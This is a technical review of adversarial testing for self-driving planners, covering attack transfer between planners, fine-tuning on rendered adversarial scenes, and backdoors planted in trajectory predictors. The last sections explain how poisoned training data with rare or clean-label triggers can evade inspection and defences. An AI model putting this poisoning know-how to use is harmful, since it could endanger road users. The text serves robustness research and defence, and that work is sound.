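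### Transfer between planners that work from coordinates

*AdvDiffuser* tests transfer more directly, though its planners receive positions and a map instead of camera images. In its attack, a diffusion model generates plausible movements for all the surrounding traffic, and a much smaller network estimates which of these will lead to a collision with the ego vehicle. Only the small network has to adapt to a new planner, and 90 steps of interaction were enough to raise the collision rate of every new planner in the study.

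The study tuned four attacks on one planner and then tried them on others. The targets were a rule-based planner and three learned models of traffic acting as planners: SimNet, TrafficSim and AdvDiffuser's own diffusion model. These are the collision rates of the rule-based planner, which collided in 8.45% of scenes when the other vehicles simply replayed their recorded movements:

| Attack | Tuned on the rule-based planner | Tuned on SimNet | Tuned on TrafficSim |
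|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 18.54% | 16.20% | 15.96% |
| STRIVE | 10.33% | 9.56% | 10.03% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.56% | 10.74% | 9.62% |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03% | 11.03% | 11.50% |

AdvDiffuser lost none of its effect when it moved from a learned planner to the rule-based one, which the study presents as its main advantage. But even when tuned on the rule-based planner, it added less than 3 percentage points over the replayed traffic. Tuning seems to have contributed very little to its effect on this target, so transfer could take little away. AdvSim lost about a quarter of its effect, but its increase was much larger to begin with, and it remained the most dangerous of the four after transfer.

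The rule-based planner resisted transferred attacks best, with a collision rate of 10 to 16%, compared with 15 to 33% for the learned planners. The study attributes this to structural similarity. An attacker succeeds more often when its model can predict the target's behavior, and a learned traffic model predicts another learned model better than it predicts a set of rules. AdvDiffuser fits this explanation, since it always caused the most collisions when the target was its own diffusion model. STRIVE fits less well. It searches inside TrafficSim, yet TrafficSim collided less often under its attacks than the other learned planners did.

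Collision rates for the learned planners in replayed traffic are also missing, as they are in Challenger's transfer test. If SimNet already collides in 15% of ordinary scenes, the rule-based planner may simply drive better, and its resistance would have nothing to do with the attacker's model.

### Altered pixels hardly transfer

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked camera-based planners by changing the images, not the traffic. Their method, DERAIL, shifts each pixel of the front camera image by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to notice. It uses white-box access and gradients to find shifts that push the plan towards other vehicles, off the road or into sudden braking.

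The tests used NAVSIM and four planners: DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. Each planner scores a fixed set of candidate paths and drives the highest-scoring one, so an attack succeeds if it raises a dangerous path's score above a safe one's. With a separate set of shifts for every image, DERAIL raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1% to 38% and the GTRS versions' rates from 8–11% to 26–51%.

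To test transfer, Bouzidi and colleagues computed one pattern of shifts on a source planner and added it unchanged to the other planners' images. The effect was close to zero between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS versions, and small within the GTRS family. A pattern computed on GTRS-DP lowered the driving score of GTRS-Dense from 0.86 to 0.78, while one computed on GTRS-Dense itself lowered it to 0.57. The GTRS-Dense pattern lowered the score of GTRS-DP from 0.87 to 0.81, while GTRS-DP's own pattern lowered it to 0.09.

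The study's "attack success rate" does not show this difference because it counts any drop in the score as a success. The rate is 100% for a transferred pattern that lowered the score of the third version, GTRS-Aug, by only 0.03.

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the results to how the planners process images. The GTRS versions share a feature-extraction network and shrink images to the same size. DiffusionDrive uses a different network and a quarter as many pixels, which removes much of a finely tuned pattern before the network receives it. This explanation is convincing, but no experiment varied the resolution and the network separately.

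### Is hostile traffic simply harder for everyone?

An obvious explanation for the contrast is that altered pixels exploit the workings of one network, while a car that cuts in is dangerous for any planner. The overall results on Adv-nuSc support this explanation, since Challenger generated its scenes without querying a planner and they still raised the collision rates of all four planners at least sixfold.

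The pairwise test seems to contradict it. Suppose every planner fails in 90% of the hard scenes and 30% of the easy ones, and half of the scenes are hard. Each planner then fails in 60% of all scenes. Three quarters of the scenes that defeat one planner are hard, so each of the others should fail in 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% of them. Every pair of planners would therefore have a lift of 75% / 60% = 1.25. The estimate for 156 scenes shows no lift for four of the six pairs.

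The two findings are compatible if the scenes are all about equally hard. Challenger ranks its scenes and keeps those with the closest encounters, so few easy ones may remain. If so, one planner's failure on a scene is not evidence that the scene is harder than the rest. The whole dataset can be difficult for every planner, while the particular scenes each one fails depend on its design. The transfer test is then poor evidence of shared weaknesses, and the general rise in collisions is better evidence. But some of that rise may come from ordinary errors in a smaller space, so it is unclear how much of it is due to weaknesses in the planners.

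Unlike Challenger, DERAIL optimises its pattern for one planner, so comparing the two directly is also misleading. Adversarial trajectories computed for a particular planner are more comparable to DERAIL. In the original AdvSim tests, such trajectories kept about a third of their effect on another lidar-based planner. CARS also caused fewer crashes with a planner other than the one it had trained against. Results for trajectory predictors were just as uneven.

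So traffic attacks are also less effective against a different planner, but they usually still have some effect. The hardness explanation accounts for this remaining effect, since a car one metre away leaves any planner little room for error. By contrast, a pixel pattern tuned to one network is only faint noise to another.

One could test this by rendering each scene with the adversarial vehicle on three paths: its original one, one computed against UniAD, and one that comes just as close to the ego vehicle but was computed without any planner. If SparseDrive failed equally often on the last two, closeness alone would explain the transfer. If it failed more often on the path computed against UniAD, the two planners would share a weakness that closeness can't explain.

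## Fine-tuning end-to-end planners on adversarial scenes

A scene that makes a planner crash can also help train it, once someone works out what the ego vehicle should have done instead. Adversarial training made trajectory predictors more robust, and *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to driving itself, training an agent by reinforcement learning in the MetaDrive simulator. Before each drive, a prediction model generates 32 paths for one nearby car. CAT picks the path that best combines plausibility with the chance of hitting the agent, which it estimates from the agent's last five drives in that scene.

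The attacks therefore change as the agent improves. The agent trained this way crashed 28% of the time against fresh attacks in 100 test scenes, compared with 43% for an agent trained on ordinary traffic and 37% for one trained on attacks computed once in advance. More than half of the reduction from 43% to 28% came from updating the attacks during training.

CAT's agent uses lidar-style distance readings, which a simulator can compute almost instantly, but a camera-based planner would need new video for every new attack. Two studies from late 2026 therefore compute a set of attacks, render it once, and fine-tune (train a little further) a finished planner on these new examples.

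### A closed-loop test with realistic images

Both studies measure the result on NeuroNCAP, a benchmark by Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024). It rebuilds 14 nuScenes sequences with a neural renderer that can produce camera images from wherever the ego vehicle goes. It removes the moving traffic and puts one car on a collision course. That car is stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, driving towards it in that lane, or crossing from the side. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds.

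Ljungbergh and colleagues built 10 stationary, 5 frontal and 5 side scenarios. Each normally runs 100 times with small random changes to the other car, which makes 2,000 runs. The overall collision rate is the average of the rates for the three types. Each run also receives a score:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision,}\\ 4\,\max(0,\ 1 - v_i/v_r) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

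Here $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ is the impact speed if the ego vehicle does nothing. A planner that halves the impact speed gets 2 points. Braking can prevent the stationary and side crashes, but the frontal ones require steering.

In the original tests, UniAD crashed in 89% of runs and VAD in 93% when they followed the paths their networks had planned. A simple rule that braked for anything the same networks detected less than two seconds ahead crashed in only 6 to 10% of runs with stationary cars, so the planners had the information they needed to stop.

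### Detected but not avoided

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues found the same weakness in newer planners (*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, October 2026). They counted the other car as detected if the planner's own detections included it at least half the time it was 5 to 35 metres away. By this measure, DiffusionDrive detected the car in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a crash, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. With thresholds from 30% to 70% instead of half, the share was still at least 89%.

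DiffusionDrive had also detected the car in about 92% of the runs that ended safely. The detection rate was thus nearly the same in crashes and safe runs, which supports the view that better detection would prevent few crashes.

Seyam and colleagues call these crashes planning failures, but the category includes wrong forecasts. For example, a planner might detect an oncoming car but expect it to return to its own lane. Ljungbergh and colleagues checked the forecasts of UniAD and VAD. When the other car was 5 to 15 metres away, UniAD's forecast of its position three seconds later overlapped the true position or came within 2 metres of it in 94% of stationary cases, 77% of frontal ones and 72% of side ones. UniAD therefore probably had a usable forecast in most of its crashes. Nobody has published the same check for SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive on this benchmark.

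### A surrogate that keeps the planner's own head

Attacking a camera-based planner with gradients would mean running the video renderer at every step. Rendering one 5.4-second scene takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, and a single attack needs around sixty renders.

Seyam and colleagues avoid this by splitting the planner in two. Its perception network turns images into features $c$, which are lists of numbers describing the scene, and its planning head $f_{\text{head}}$ turns the features into a path $\tau$. The surrogate keeps an exact, frozen copy of the head and replaces the perception network with a small adapter $A_\theta$:

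$$\hat\pi(b) = f_{\text{head}}\big(A_\theta(b)\big).$$

The input $b$ contains the true positions and recent movements of the road users, the lanes, the ego vehicle's state and its route instruction. To train the adapter, the researchers ran the real planner on nuScenes, recorded its features and paths, and adjusted $\theta$ to minimise

$$\lVert A_\theta(b) - c\rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert \hat\pi(b) - \tau\rVert^2 .$$

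The adapter has 0.83 million adjustable weights, compared with 86 million in SparseDrive and 92 million in DiffusionDrive. The planner's own head still selects the path.

One of the two checks on the surrogate is weak. The surrogate's plans were on average 0.62 metres from SparseDrive's, about as far as SparseDrive's were from the human driver's path (0.61 metres). Seyam and colleagues treat this as a sign of fidelity, but a surrogate that returned the human driver's path would score just as well.

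The collision check is more convincing. The planners' paths collide with something in only about 1.5% of ordinary nuScenes samples, but when the surrogate predicted a collision, the real planner also had one in 60% of cases for SparseDrive and 67% for DiffusionDrive. The surrogates failed to predict a little under half of the real collisions, so the search probably misses some of each planner's weaknesses.

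### From attacks to training examples

The search adjusts one car's accelerations and steering angles by gradient descent, with the usual penalties to keep the attack plausible. It pulls the car's path towards the one the surrogate plans for the ego vehicle and makes both cars reach the meeting point at the same time. The surrogate replans at several moments, so the search accounts for the ego vehicle's reaction.

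Repeated searches of this kind tend to find the same crash. Seyam and colleagues therefore use MAP-Elites, which searches for many different good solutions. It sorts the attacks into a 5 × 5 grid by the angle of approach and the difference between the two cars' arrival times, and in each cell it keeps the attack that comes closest to the ego vehicle. Each recorded scene then contributes the closest attack in its grid. The search produced six types of attack that nobody had specified. Those against DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those against SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and cars braking in front.

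A second search holds the attacker's path fixed and looks for an escape, trying paths that range from braking to accelerating and from left to right. The escape with the most clearance becomes the label, the path the planner should learn to produce. The researchers discard scenes in which no path stays 4 metres clear after a one-second reaction delay, which removed 15% of the attacks. As with STRIVE's escapes, some labels may require the planner to react before the danger is obvious.

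The researchers rendered 50 scenes for each planner. Per planner, the search took about 30 GPU-hours and the rendering about 70. Searching with the real planner would have taken about 4,300. Before fine-tuning, SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. The researchers fine-tuned the planners on a mix of these scenes and ordinary nuScenes data, changing only layers in the planning head.

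### What 50 scenes achieved

For comparison, Seyam and colleagues trained the same planners on three other sets of 50 scenes, using the same renderer and training procedure. Recovery scenes have no hostile car and teach the ego vehicle to return to its path. Scripted scenes put a stationary or oncoming car on its route. The third set uses Challenger's search, with the recorded path as the label. The table gives collision rates on NeuroNCAP, averaged over three training runs:

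| Training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Challenger's search | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Fine-tuning on attacks against the planner itself reduced the collision rate by 56% for SparseDrive and 49% for DiffusionDrive. SparseDrive improved with every training set that contained a hostile car, while DiffusionDrive improved little with any set except the attacks against it. On ordinary nuScenes scenes, neither planner collided more often than before fine-tuning, and the average error rose by at most 0.06 metres.

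The better labels explain only part of DiffusionDrive's gain. When the researchers kept the scripted scenes but used solved escapes as labels, its collision rate was 30.8%. Using maximum braking as the label every time gave 33.1%. The further drop from 30.8% to 19.2% came from the attacks.

After training on its own attacks, SparseDrive no longer hit stationary cars. The scores for each crash type imply that roughly three quarters or more of the remaining crashes were frontal.

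NeuroNCAP uses a different renderer from the one that produced the training scenes, so the planners learned more than the look of the generated video. But the cars in NeuroNCAP follow scripted paths, and Seyam and colleagues don't report how the fine-tuned planners perform against a new run of the same adversarial search.

### Whether one planner's scenes help another

Seyam and colleagues also fine-tuned each planner on the scenes computed against the other:

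| Attacks computed against | SparseDrive's collision rate | DiffusionDrive's collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

SparseDrive kept 12.3 of its 15.8 points of improvement when it trained on scenes with attacks computed against DiffusionDrive. DiffusionDrive kept only 6.7 of its 18.3 points when it trained on scenes with attacks computed against SparseDrive. It reached 30.8%, the same as with scripted scenes and solved escapes, so the attacks on SparseDrive helped it no more than a stationary or oncoming car placed by a script.

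The two planners tended to fail in the same Challenger scenes, but training on one planner's failures did not help the other much in both directions. Planners that fail in the same scenes therefore won't necessarily improve with the same training.

Each planner did best on its own scenes in every training run, but all the runs used the same two sets of 50 scenes. One set could be better training material for any planner. That can't explain why each planner did best on its own set, but it could explain why the gap was 11.6 points for DiffusionDrive and only 3.5 for SparseDrive.

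The mix of attack types is another possible cause. If DiffusionDrive benefits mainly from training on cut-ins, cut-ins computed against any planner might help it just as much. Training it on equal numbers of each type from both sets would show whether it still matters which planner the attacks were computed against.

### Threats built without a planner

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) built the scenes in *CriticalScenes* without attacking any planner. They reconstructed 53 nuScenes scenes with Street Gaussians, which represents a street as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and each vehicle as a separate cloud. A program can then move a car and render the scene from new viewpoints.

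The program picks a point on the ego vehicle's recorded path, 5 to 15 seconds ahead, where the collision should happen. It looks for a starting position from which another car could reach that point in time, and chooses a car that the original cameras recorded from suitable angles. Hybrid A*, a path-planning algorithm for vehicles that can't move sideways, computes that car's path. The program times the car's movement so that both cars reach the collision point together if the ego vehicle does not react.

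The label for each scene is an escape by steering or braking. If a moving car approaches head-on, the escape must involve steering, and the program rejects the scene if it finds none. An image-repair network then removes rendering faults. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 gave a feasible threat. The researchers selected 259 of these for rendering and kept 188 after quality checks. They used 100 for training and 20 from other source scenes for open-loop testing.

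SparseDrive plans by choosing among 18 typical paths, called anchors, and adjusting them to the scene. Theocharous and colleagues added nine anchors taken from the escapes before they fine-tuned it. UniAD has no such list, so they changed only its weights. These are the NeuroNCAP collision rates before and after:

| Planner | Frontal | Stationary | Side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 69.0% → 50.6% | 56.3% → 19.7% | 32.8% → 14.4% | 52.7% → 28.2% |
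| UniAD | 90.2% → 94.0% | 33.1% → 23.1% | 76.8% → 78.4% | 66.7% → 65.2% |

With the new anchors but no training, SparseDrive's collision rate rose to 57.0%. The study does not include a version trained with the original 18 anchors, so it is unclear whether SparseDrive needed the new ones.

The 28.2% figure may be slightly too favorable. SparseDrive's closed-loop results were best after two rounds of training and then got worse, and the researchers report the second-round version. If they chose that version by its NeuroNCAP results, they selected and tested the model on the same benchmark.

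SparseDrive gained a lot from fine-tuning on attacks aimed at no particular planner. This is consistent with the results of Seyam and colleagues, where even scripted scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate by more than a third. Theocharous and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that UniAD gained little because a planner with dedicated evasive anchors can learn escapes more easily.

Post-processing is another possible explanation. After UniAD's network plans a path, an optional step moves each point away from where the network expects other road users to be. UniAD's 66.7% before training is close to the 68.7% that Ljungbergh and colleagues measured with this step, and far from the 88.6% without it. The step was therefore probably active, and it could have hidden some of what the network learned.

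### Why SparseDrive's starting rates differ

SparseDrive started at 28.0% in one study and 52.7% in the other. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports 93.9% for the official SparseDrive weights on the same benchmark. After fine-tuning, the planner in the November study crashed about as often as the one in the October study did before fine-tuning.

Different model weights are an unlikely cause, because all three studies report an average error of 0.61 metres for SparseDrive on ordinary nuScenes scenes, which matches the smaller of its two published versions. The averaging is not the cause either, since both 2026 studies count the three scenario types equally.

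The scores narrow the search. In the study by Seyam and colleagues, the original SparseDrive scored 4.935 with stationary cars, 0.065 below the maximum. Each crash costs between 1 and 5 points, so it must have crashed in between 1.3% and 6.5% of those runs. Theocharous and colleagues measured 56.3%. The same reasoning, combined with the overall rate, gives these ranges:

| Type | Seyam and colleagues (calculated) | Theocharous and colleagues |
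|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1 to 7% | 56.3% |
| Frontal | 26 to 51% | 69.0% |
| Side | 32 to 57% | 32.8% |

At least two thirds of the gap comes from stationary cars, and almost none from cars crossing from the side. A safety step after planning can produce this pattern. In the original NeuroNCAP tests, UniAD's post-processing cut the crash rate from 87.8% to 34.8% for stationary cars, but only from 79.6% to 78.8% for cars crossing from the side.

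*SparseDrive* describes its own safety step, which gives a score of zero to any candidate path that would collide with another road user's predicted path, then picks the highest-scoring path from the rest. Seyam and colleagues say they left each planner's inference pipeline unchanged, which suggests that this step was active. Theocharous and colleagues don't mention the step. *Bridging Past and Future* lists SparseDrive as running without post-processing, but it uses "post-processing" to mean UniAD's method.

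If only Seyam and colleagues had the safety step switched on, that would explain their lower rate. The 41-point gap between the other two studies would still need another explanation, perhaps in the code that connects the planner to the simulator. These differences are unexplained, but running the released weights with and without the safety step in one copy of NeuroNCAP would test the most obvious possible cause.

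Until then, we can't tell from the final rates of 12.2% and 28.2% which training method is better. The ranking of planners also varies between studies. SparseDrive crashed less often than UniAD in the November study but more often in *Bridging Past and Future*. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found SparseDrive the weakest of four planners on its own closed-loop benchmark.

### Open-loop gains without closed-loop safety

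Both studies also tested the planners in open loop. The two kinds of test often disagreed about whether training had helped:

| Planner and training scenes | Open-loop result | NeuroNCAP collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, Challenger's search | Collisions 1.67% → 0.63% | 37.5% → 38.8% |
| DiffusionDrive, attacks on itself | Collisions 1.67% → 1.02% | 37.5% → 19.2% |
| UniAD, CriticalScenes | Error after 3 s 16.8 m → 2.0 m | 66.7% → 65.2% |
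| SparseDrive, CriticalScenes | Error after 3 s 2.0 m → 2.4 m | 52.7% → 28.2% |

DiffusionDrive's open-loop collisions are measured on Challenger's scenes, where the recorded path is always safe. Training on scenes from Challenger's search, with the recorded path as the label, teaches the planner to hold its course. This avoids collisions in the open-loop test but leads to a crash on NeuroNCAP.

UniAD's open-loop gain may have had little to do with avoiding cars. Before training, its plans for the 20 held-out scenes were off by 7.2 metres after one second, compared with 0.6 metres for SparseDrive. Failing to swerve would not cause such a large error so soon. The error suggests that UniAD planned a badly wrong speed, perhaps because it handled some input in the generated data poorly. Training could have corrected that without teaching UniAD to avoid anything. However, its open-loop collision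 rate after three seconds also fell, from 9.6% to 3.6%, though this improvement did not carry over to closed-loop driving.

SparseDrive's error rose because the test measures each plan's distance from a single escape trajectory. If that trajectory swerves left and the planner brakes in time instead, the plan is safe but counts as wrong. SparseDrive's open-loop collision rate on the same scenes fell from 10.8% to 7.7%, so the collision rate reflected the improvement better than distance did in this case, though it still understated it.

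## Backdoors planted in trajectory predictors

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a backdoor by pairing a chosen pattern, the trigger, with a wrong response. Fine-tuning can make a planner safer in a similar way, by pairing threats with safe responses.

A triggered backdoor in a trajectory predictor produces a false forecast for another road user. The planner works as intended, but it reacts to a movement that will not happen. Chen and colleagues instead planted backdoors that make the ego vehicle itself act.

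### A small poisoned dataset

Suppose a training set has 1,000 scenes, each with a target car that drives straight and another car behind it. An attacker alters 50 of them. In those scenes, the car behind brakes to a stop within two seconds, and the attacker replaces the target car's recorded future with a right turn. The false path is on average 6 metres from the straight one.

A predictor that always forecasts straight driving is wrong by 6 metres in 50 of the 1,000 scenes, which adds 0.3 metres to its average training error. It can remove that error by learning that a car will turn right when the vehicle behind it brakes hard. No unaltered scene contradicts this rule, so learning it does not increase the error in those scenes.

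Now suppose that one in 1,000 clean test scenes happens to contain the same braking. The predictor wrongly forecasts a turn in that scene, and its average error over the test set rises by 6 / 1,000 metres, or 6 millimetres. In general, the rise is

$$\Delta = q\,h,$$

where $q$ is the share of clean test scenes that contain the trigger and $h$ is the extra error in those scenes. With a rare trigger, $\Delta$ is tiny however large $h$ is.

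A backdoor works badly if its trigger is common in ordinary traffic. Suppose the trigger is just a car 25 metres behind the target, which appears in 20% of ordinary scenes. If the attacker poisons 100 of 1,000 training scenes, 180 of the other 900 show the same pattern followed by straight driving. These outnumber the poisoned scenes, so the predictor still forecasts straight driving. If the attacker poisons 300 scenes, only 140 ordinary ones show the pattern, and the predictor forecasts the false turn. But it also does so in 20% of clean test scenes, which raises its average error by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 metres, and a developer would notice that.

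### Which triggers a predictor learns

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) tested several triggers on the AutoBot predictor with nuScenes. Their attacker can alter part of the training data, including the recorded future trajectories, but does not control the model or its training. The attacker later performs the trigger by driving near the ego vehicle, so the trigger has to be drivable and reasonably safe for the attacker. The false forecast only has to look plausible.

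In the first tests, the false forecast was that the target car would brake. The table gives the ADE in metres. With the trigger present, the ADE measures distance from the attacker's false forecast, so a low number means the backdoor works. An unpoisoned model was about 8.4 metres from the false forecast, and its normal error was 3.5 metres.

| Trigger | With trigger, 10% of data poisoned | With trigger, 30% poisoned | Without trigger, 30% poisoned |
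|---|---|---|---|
| A car 25 m ahead of the target | 5.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| A car 25 m behind the target | 5.9 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| A car braking at a random place nearby | 6.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| A car slowing, speeding up and slowing again | not given | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Like the common trigger in the invented dataset, the two position triggers worked well only when the attacker poisoned 30% of the data, and they raised the normal error. Messaoud and colleagues suggest the same reason, that ordinary cars often occupy those positions. The slowing and speeding pattern worked better than plain braking. The researchers chose it because it was rare in nuScenes, but it also had a fixed shape, while the braking pattern depended on the car's initial speed.

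A trigger in which one car copies another's movements worked well with 10% of the data poisoned and changed the normal error by at most 5 centimetres. But the attacker must coordinate two cars in traffic, so Messaoud and colleagues concentrated on a "composite" trigger that one driver can perform by combining a position with a manoeuvre, such as braking behind the target car.

Putting the trigger car behind the target makes the test more convincing. If a car in front brakes, it is sensible to predict that the target will brake too. Drivers have much less reason to respond to braking behind them, so a predictor that changes its forecast when the car behind brakes has probably learned a false connection.

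With the composite trigger, poisoning 5% of the data, or about 1,600 of the 32,186 training examples, was enough to plant the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the poisoned model matched the false forecast about as closely as it normally matched real trajectories. Its predictions were 6.7 metres from the true trajectory for false braking and 4.6 metres for a false right turn, compared with 3.5 metres without poisoning.

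Messaoud and colleagues describe the rise in normal error as slight and below 1 metre. That is a loose limit when the normal error is 3.5 metres, and even a half-metre rise might make a developer suspicious.

They also don't report how the model responds to behaviour that resembles the trigger, such as a car that brakes more gently in the same place. One of their defence tests suggests that the trigger may be less specific than intended, and that an ordinary car in the right place might activate the backdoor. They removed every vehicle's history except its last position, so the model couldn't observe any braking. With 30% of the data poisoned, the model still learned the backdoor, and its distance from the false forecast grew by only about 30 centimetres.

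### When several forecasts hide the backdoor

AutoBot can return five forecasts, but the usual score counts only the one closest to the car's actual path. If a poisoned model predicts one correct path and four false turns for a car driving straight, it still gets a perfect score, even if it gives the false turns a high probability and the planner acts on them.

The same scoring makes an attack look more successful than it is. When an unpoisoned model made five forecasts, the closest was 3.3 metres from the false braking path, compared with about 8.4 metres when it made only one. This may be because one of the five forecasts was slow anyway. An evaluation therefore needs to compare a poisoned model with an unpoisoned one given the same trigger, and to check which forecast the planner would use.

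In a 2024 version of the study, Messaoud and colleagues propose the miss rate as a clearer measure of success. A set of forecasts counts as a miss if none of them ends close enough to the true endpoint. This gives a yes or no for each scene, but it still doesn't account for a false forecast that appears alongside a correct one.

### Looking for false futures in the data

A false right turn may take the target car off the road, which a map check can detect. In the 2023 tests, the share of future trajectories that left the road rose from 5% in clean data to 9% when 10% of the data was poisoned and 17% when 30% was. False braking keeps the car on its original path, so the same check did not detect it.

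Messaoud and colleagues also tried to defend against the backdoor by hiding information during training. The most effective method randomly removed three quarters of the vehicles around the target, often including the trigger car. This raised the normal error by only about 10 centimetres. It also removed most of the backdoor's effect, as measured by the distance between the model's forecasts under the trigger and the attacker's false forecast. With 10% of the data poisoned, that distance was 7.5 metres, only 1 metre less than for an unpoisoned model.

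With 30% of the data poisoned, the backdoor survived with an error only 80 centimetres higher, and the researchers concluded that masking does not solve the problem. That is fair for an attacker who controls that much of the data, but for smaller shares, their results suggest that masking is more useful than they concluded.

The third defence helps people inspect the data by hand. An algorithm called k-means sorts the recorded futures into groups of similar shape, and someone looks at a few examples from each group. If a share $p$ of the examples is poisoned, the chance of missing all of them in $n$ random draws is $(1-p)^n$. To keep that chance below 1%, the inspector needs

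$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

Seven examples are enough in a group where half of the futures are false. The inspector doesn't know which group that is, so they have to check every group. Messaoud and colleagues found that fewer than 200 examples were enough in total, even with 5% of the data poisoned.

Random inspection without any grouping is cheaper in that case:

| Share of data poisoned | Random examples needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
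|---|---|
| 30% | 13 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |

According to the abstract of the 2024 version, off-road checks, masking and grouping are no better than random inspection, but the conclusion still recommends grouping.

Grouping could still help if poisoned examples were much rarer. If they made up half of one small group out of 20, checking seven examples per group would take 140 inspections instead of thousands. Neither of the main studies reports an attack with less than 5% of the data poisoned, so it is unclear whether an attack with so few poisoned examples would work. Both calculations also assume that an inspector recognises a false future on sight.

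### Poison that leaves the recorded future unchanged

Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *IMPOSITION*, designed an attack to defeat that kind of inspection. It makes poisoned examples in two steps:

1. The attacker searches for movements of surrounding vehicles that push a surrogate predictor towards a chosen error, such as a false lane change. This resembles an inference-time attack, and it uses the limits on speed and acceleration from the 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues. These movements become the trigger.
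2. The attacker makes a milder version for the training data. The vehicles must follow drivable, safe-looking paths, and the target car keeps its true future.

An example with a correct future can plant a backdoor because each training example shifts the model's weights in some direction. The second step adjusts the surrounding vehicles' paths until the correctly labelled example shifts the weights in nearly the direction the attacker wants. After training on many such examples, the model is more likely to make the chosen error when the full trigger is present.

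The attacker needs a surrogate model and a way to get poisoned data into the developer's training set, but doesn't need to know the developer's model or training method. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues published a revised version at CVPR in 2024, in which the second step also hides the attacking vehicle's movements within the layout of the road.

### Success rates for forecasts

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the model chooses the wrong class, but a forecast always has some error, so Pourkeshavarz and colleagues set thresholds. "Clean accuracy" is the share of ordinary samples on which the poisoned model's error is less than 0.5 metres higher than the clean model's. "Attack success rate" is the share of triggered samples on which the error rises by more than 1 metre. For example, if the clean model's error is 2 metres, a poisoned model with an error of 2.3 metres on an ordinary sample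 counts as accurate, and an error of 3.4 metres with the trigger counts as a successful attack.

*IMPOSITION* reports these results on nuScenes, with 5% of the data poisoned and the thresholds applied to ADE. The last two rows use simple, hand-designed triggers.

| Surrogate | Poisoned model | ADE without → with trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | AgentFormer | 2.01 → 4.39 m | 91% | 89% |
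| AgentFormer | Trajectron++ | 2.09 → 4.18 m | 90% | 77% |
| Trajectron++ | Trajectron++ | 2.42 → 3.84 m | 93% | 84% |
| Trajectron++ | AgentFormer | 2.58 → 3.63 m | 84% | 78% |
| None | AgentFormer | 2.34 → 4.01 m | 79% | 61% |
| None | Trajectron++ | 2.88 → 3.86 m | 77% | 60% |

The success rate fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when the surrogate and the poisoned model had different designs. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call this drop negligible, which is too strong, but the attack clearly doesn't depend on copying the developer's model. The choice of surrogate had a larger effect on the size of the errors. The trigger increased ADE by 2.1 to 2.4 metres with AgentFormer as the surrogate and by 1.1 to 1.4 metres with Trajectron++. It increased FDE more with Trajectron++, by about 5 metres compared with about 3 for AgentFormer.

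Some attacks were better hidden than others. The two AgentFormer models poisoned with optimised triggers had normal errors of 2.01 and 2.58 metres, so at least one of them must differ noticeably from the clean model. But retraining a clean model from a different random start would also push some ordinary samples outside the 0.5-metre limit. Measuring that variation would show how much of the loss in clean accuracy the poison causes.

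A more serious gap is that no clean model was tested with the trigger. The attacker found the trigger by searching for movements that mislead a surrogate model, and such movements can also mislead an unpoisoned predictor. The effect may be modest, since Cao and colleagues found that adversarial paths distort forecasts for nearby cars much less than forecasts for the adversarial vehicle itself. Without a test on a clean model, however, the success rate doesn't separate the backdoor's effect from that of an ordinary inference-time attack. The success rate also counts any large error, even one in a direction the attacker didn't choose.

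The supplement to the CVPR version of *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reports a better-hidden attack on newer predictors, with thresholds based on the Argoverse dataset. With MMTransformer as the surrogate, poisoning the HiVT predictor raised its normal error only from 0.66 to 0.75 metres, while its error with the trigger was 3.67 metres. Clean accuracy was 95% and attack success was 91%, though some of the supplement's tables swap these two figures. Using HiVT as its own surrogate raised clean accuracy to 98% and attack success to 96%.

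With stricter thresholds, clean accuracy was still 85% (at 0.25 metres) and attack success was still 89% (at 2 metres). Random noise added to the test data to represent imperfect driving and sensing lowered attack success by about 5 percentage points.

### Defences against the hidden poison

Poisoned examples sometimes produce a separate cluster of activations inside the model. A defence called activation clustering looks for that cluster and removes the examples in it. In *IMPOSITION*, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 89% to 87%, because the poisoned examples produced activations much like those of clean ones. Another defence limits how much each example can change the model's weights during training and adds noise to the change. It lowered the attack's success rate to 85%, but it lowered accuracy on clean examples more, from 92% to 83%.

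The supplement also tests smoothing the training trajectories, with mixed results for HiVT:

| Training data | Normal error | Error with trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.66 m | – | – |
| Clean, smoothed | 0.78 m | – | – |
| Poisoned | 0.75 m | 3.67 m | 91% |
| Poisoned, smoothed | 2.18 m | 2.94 m | 88% |

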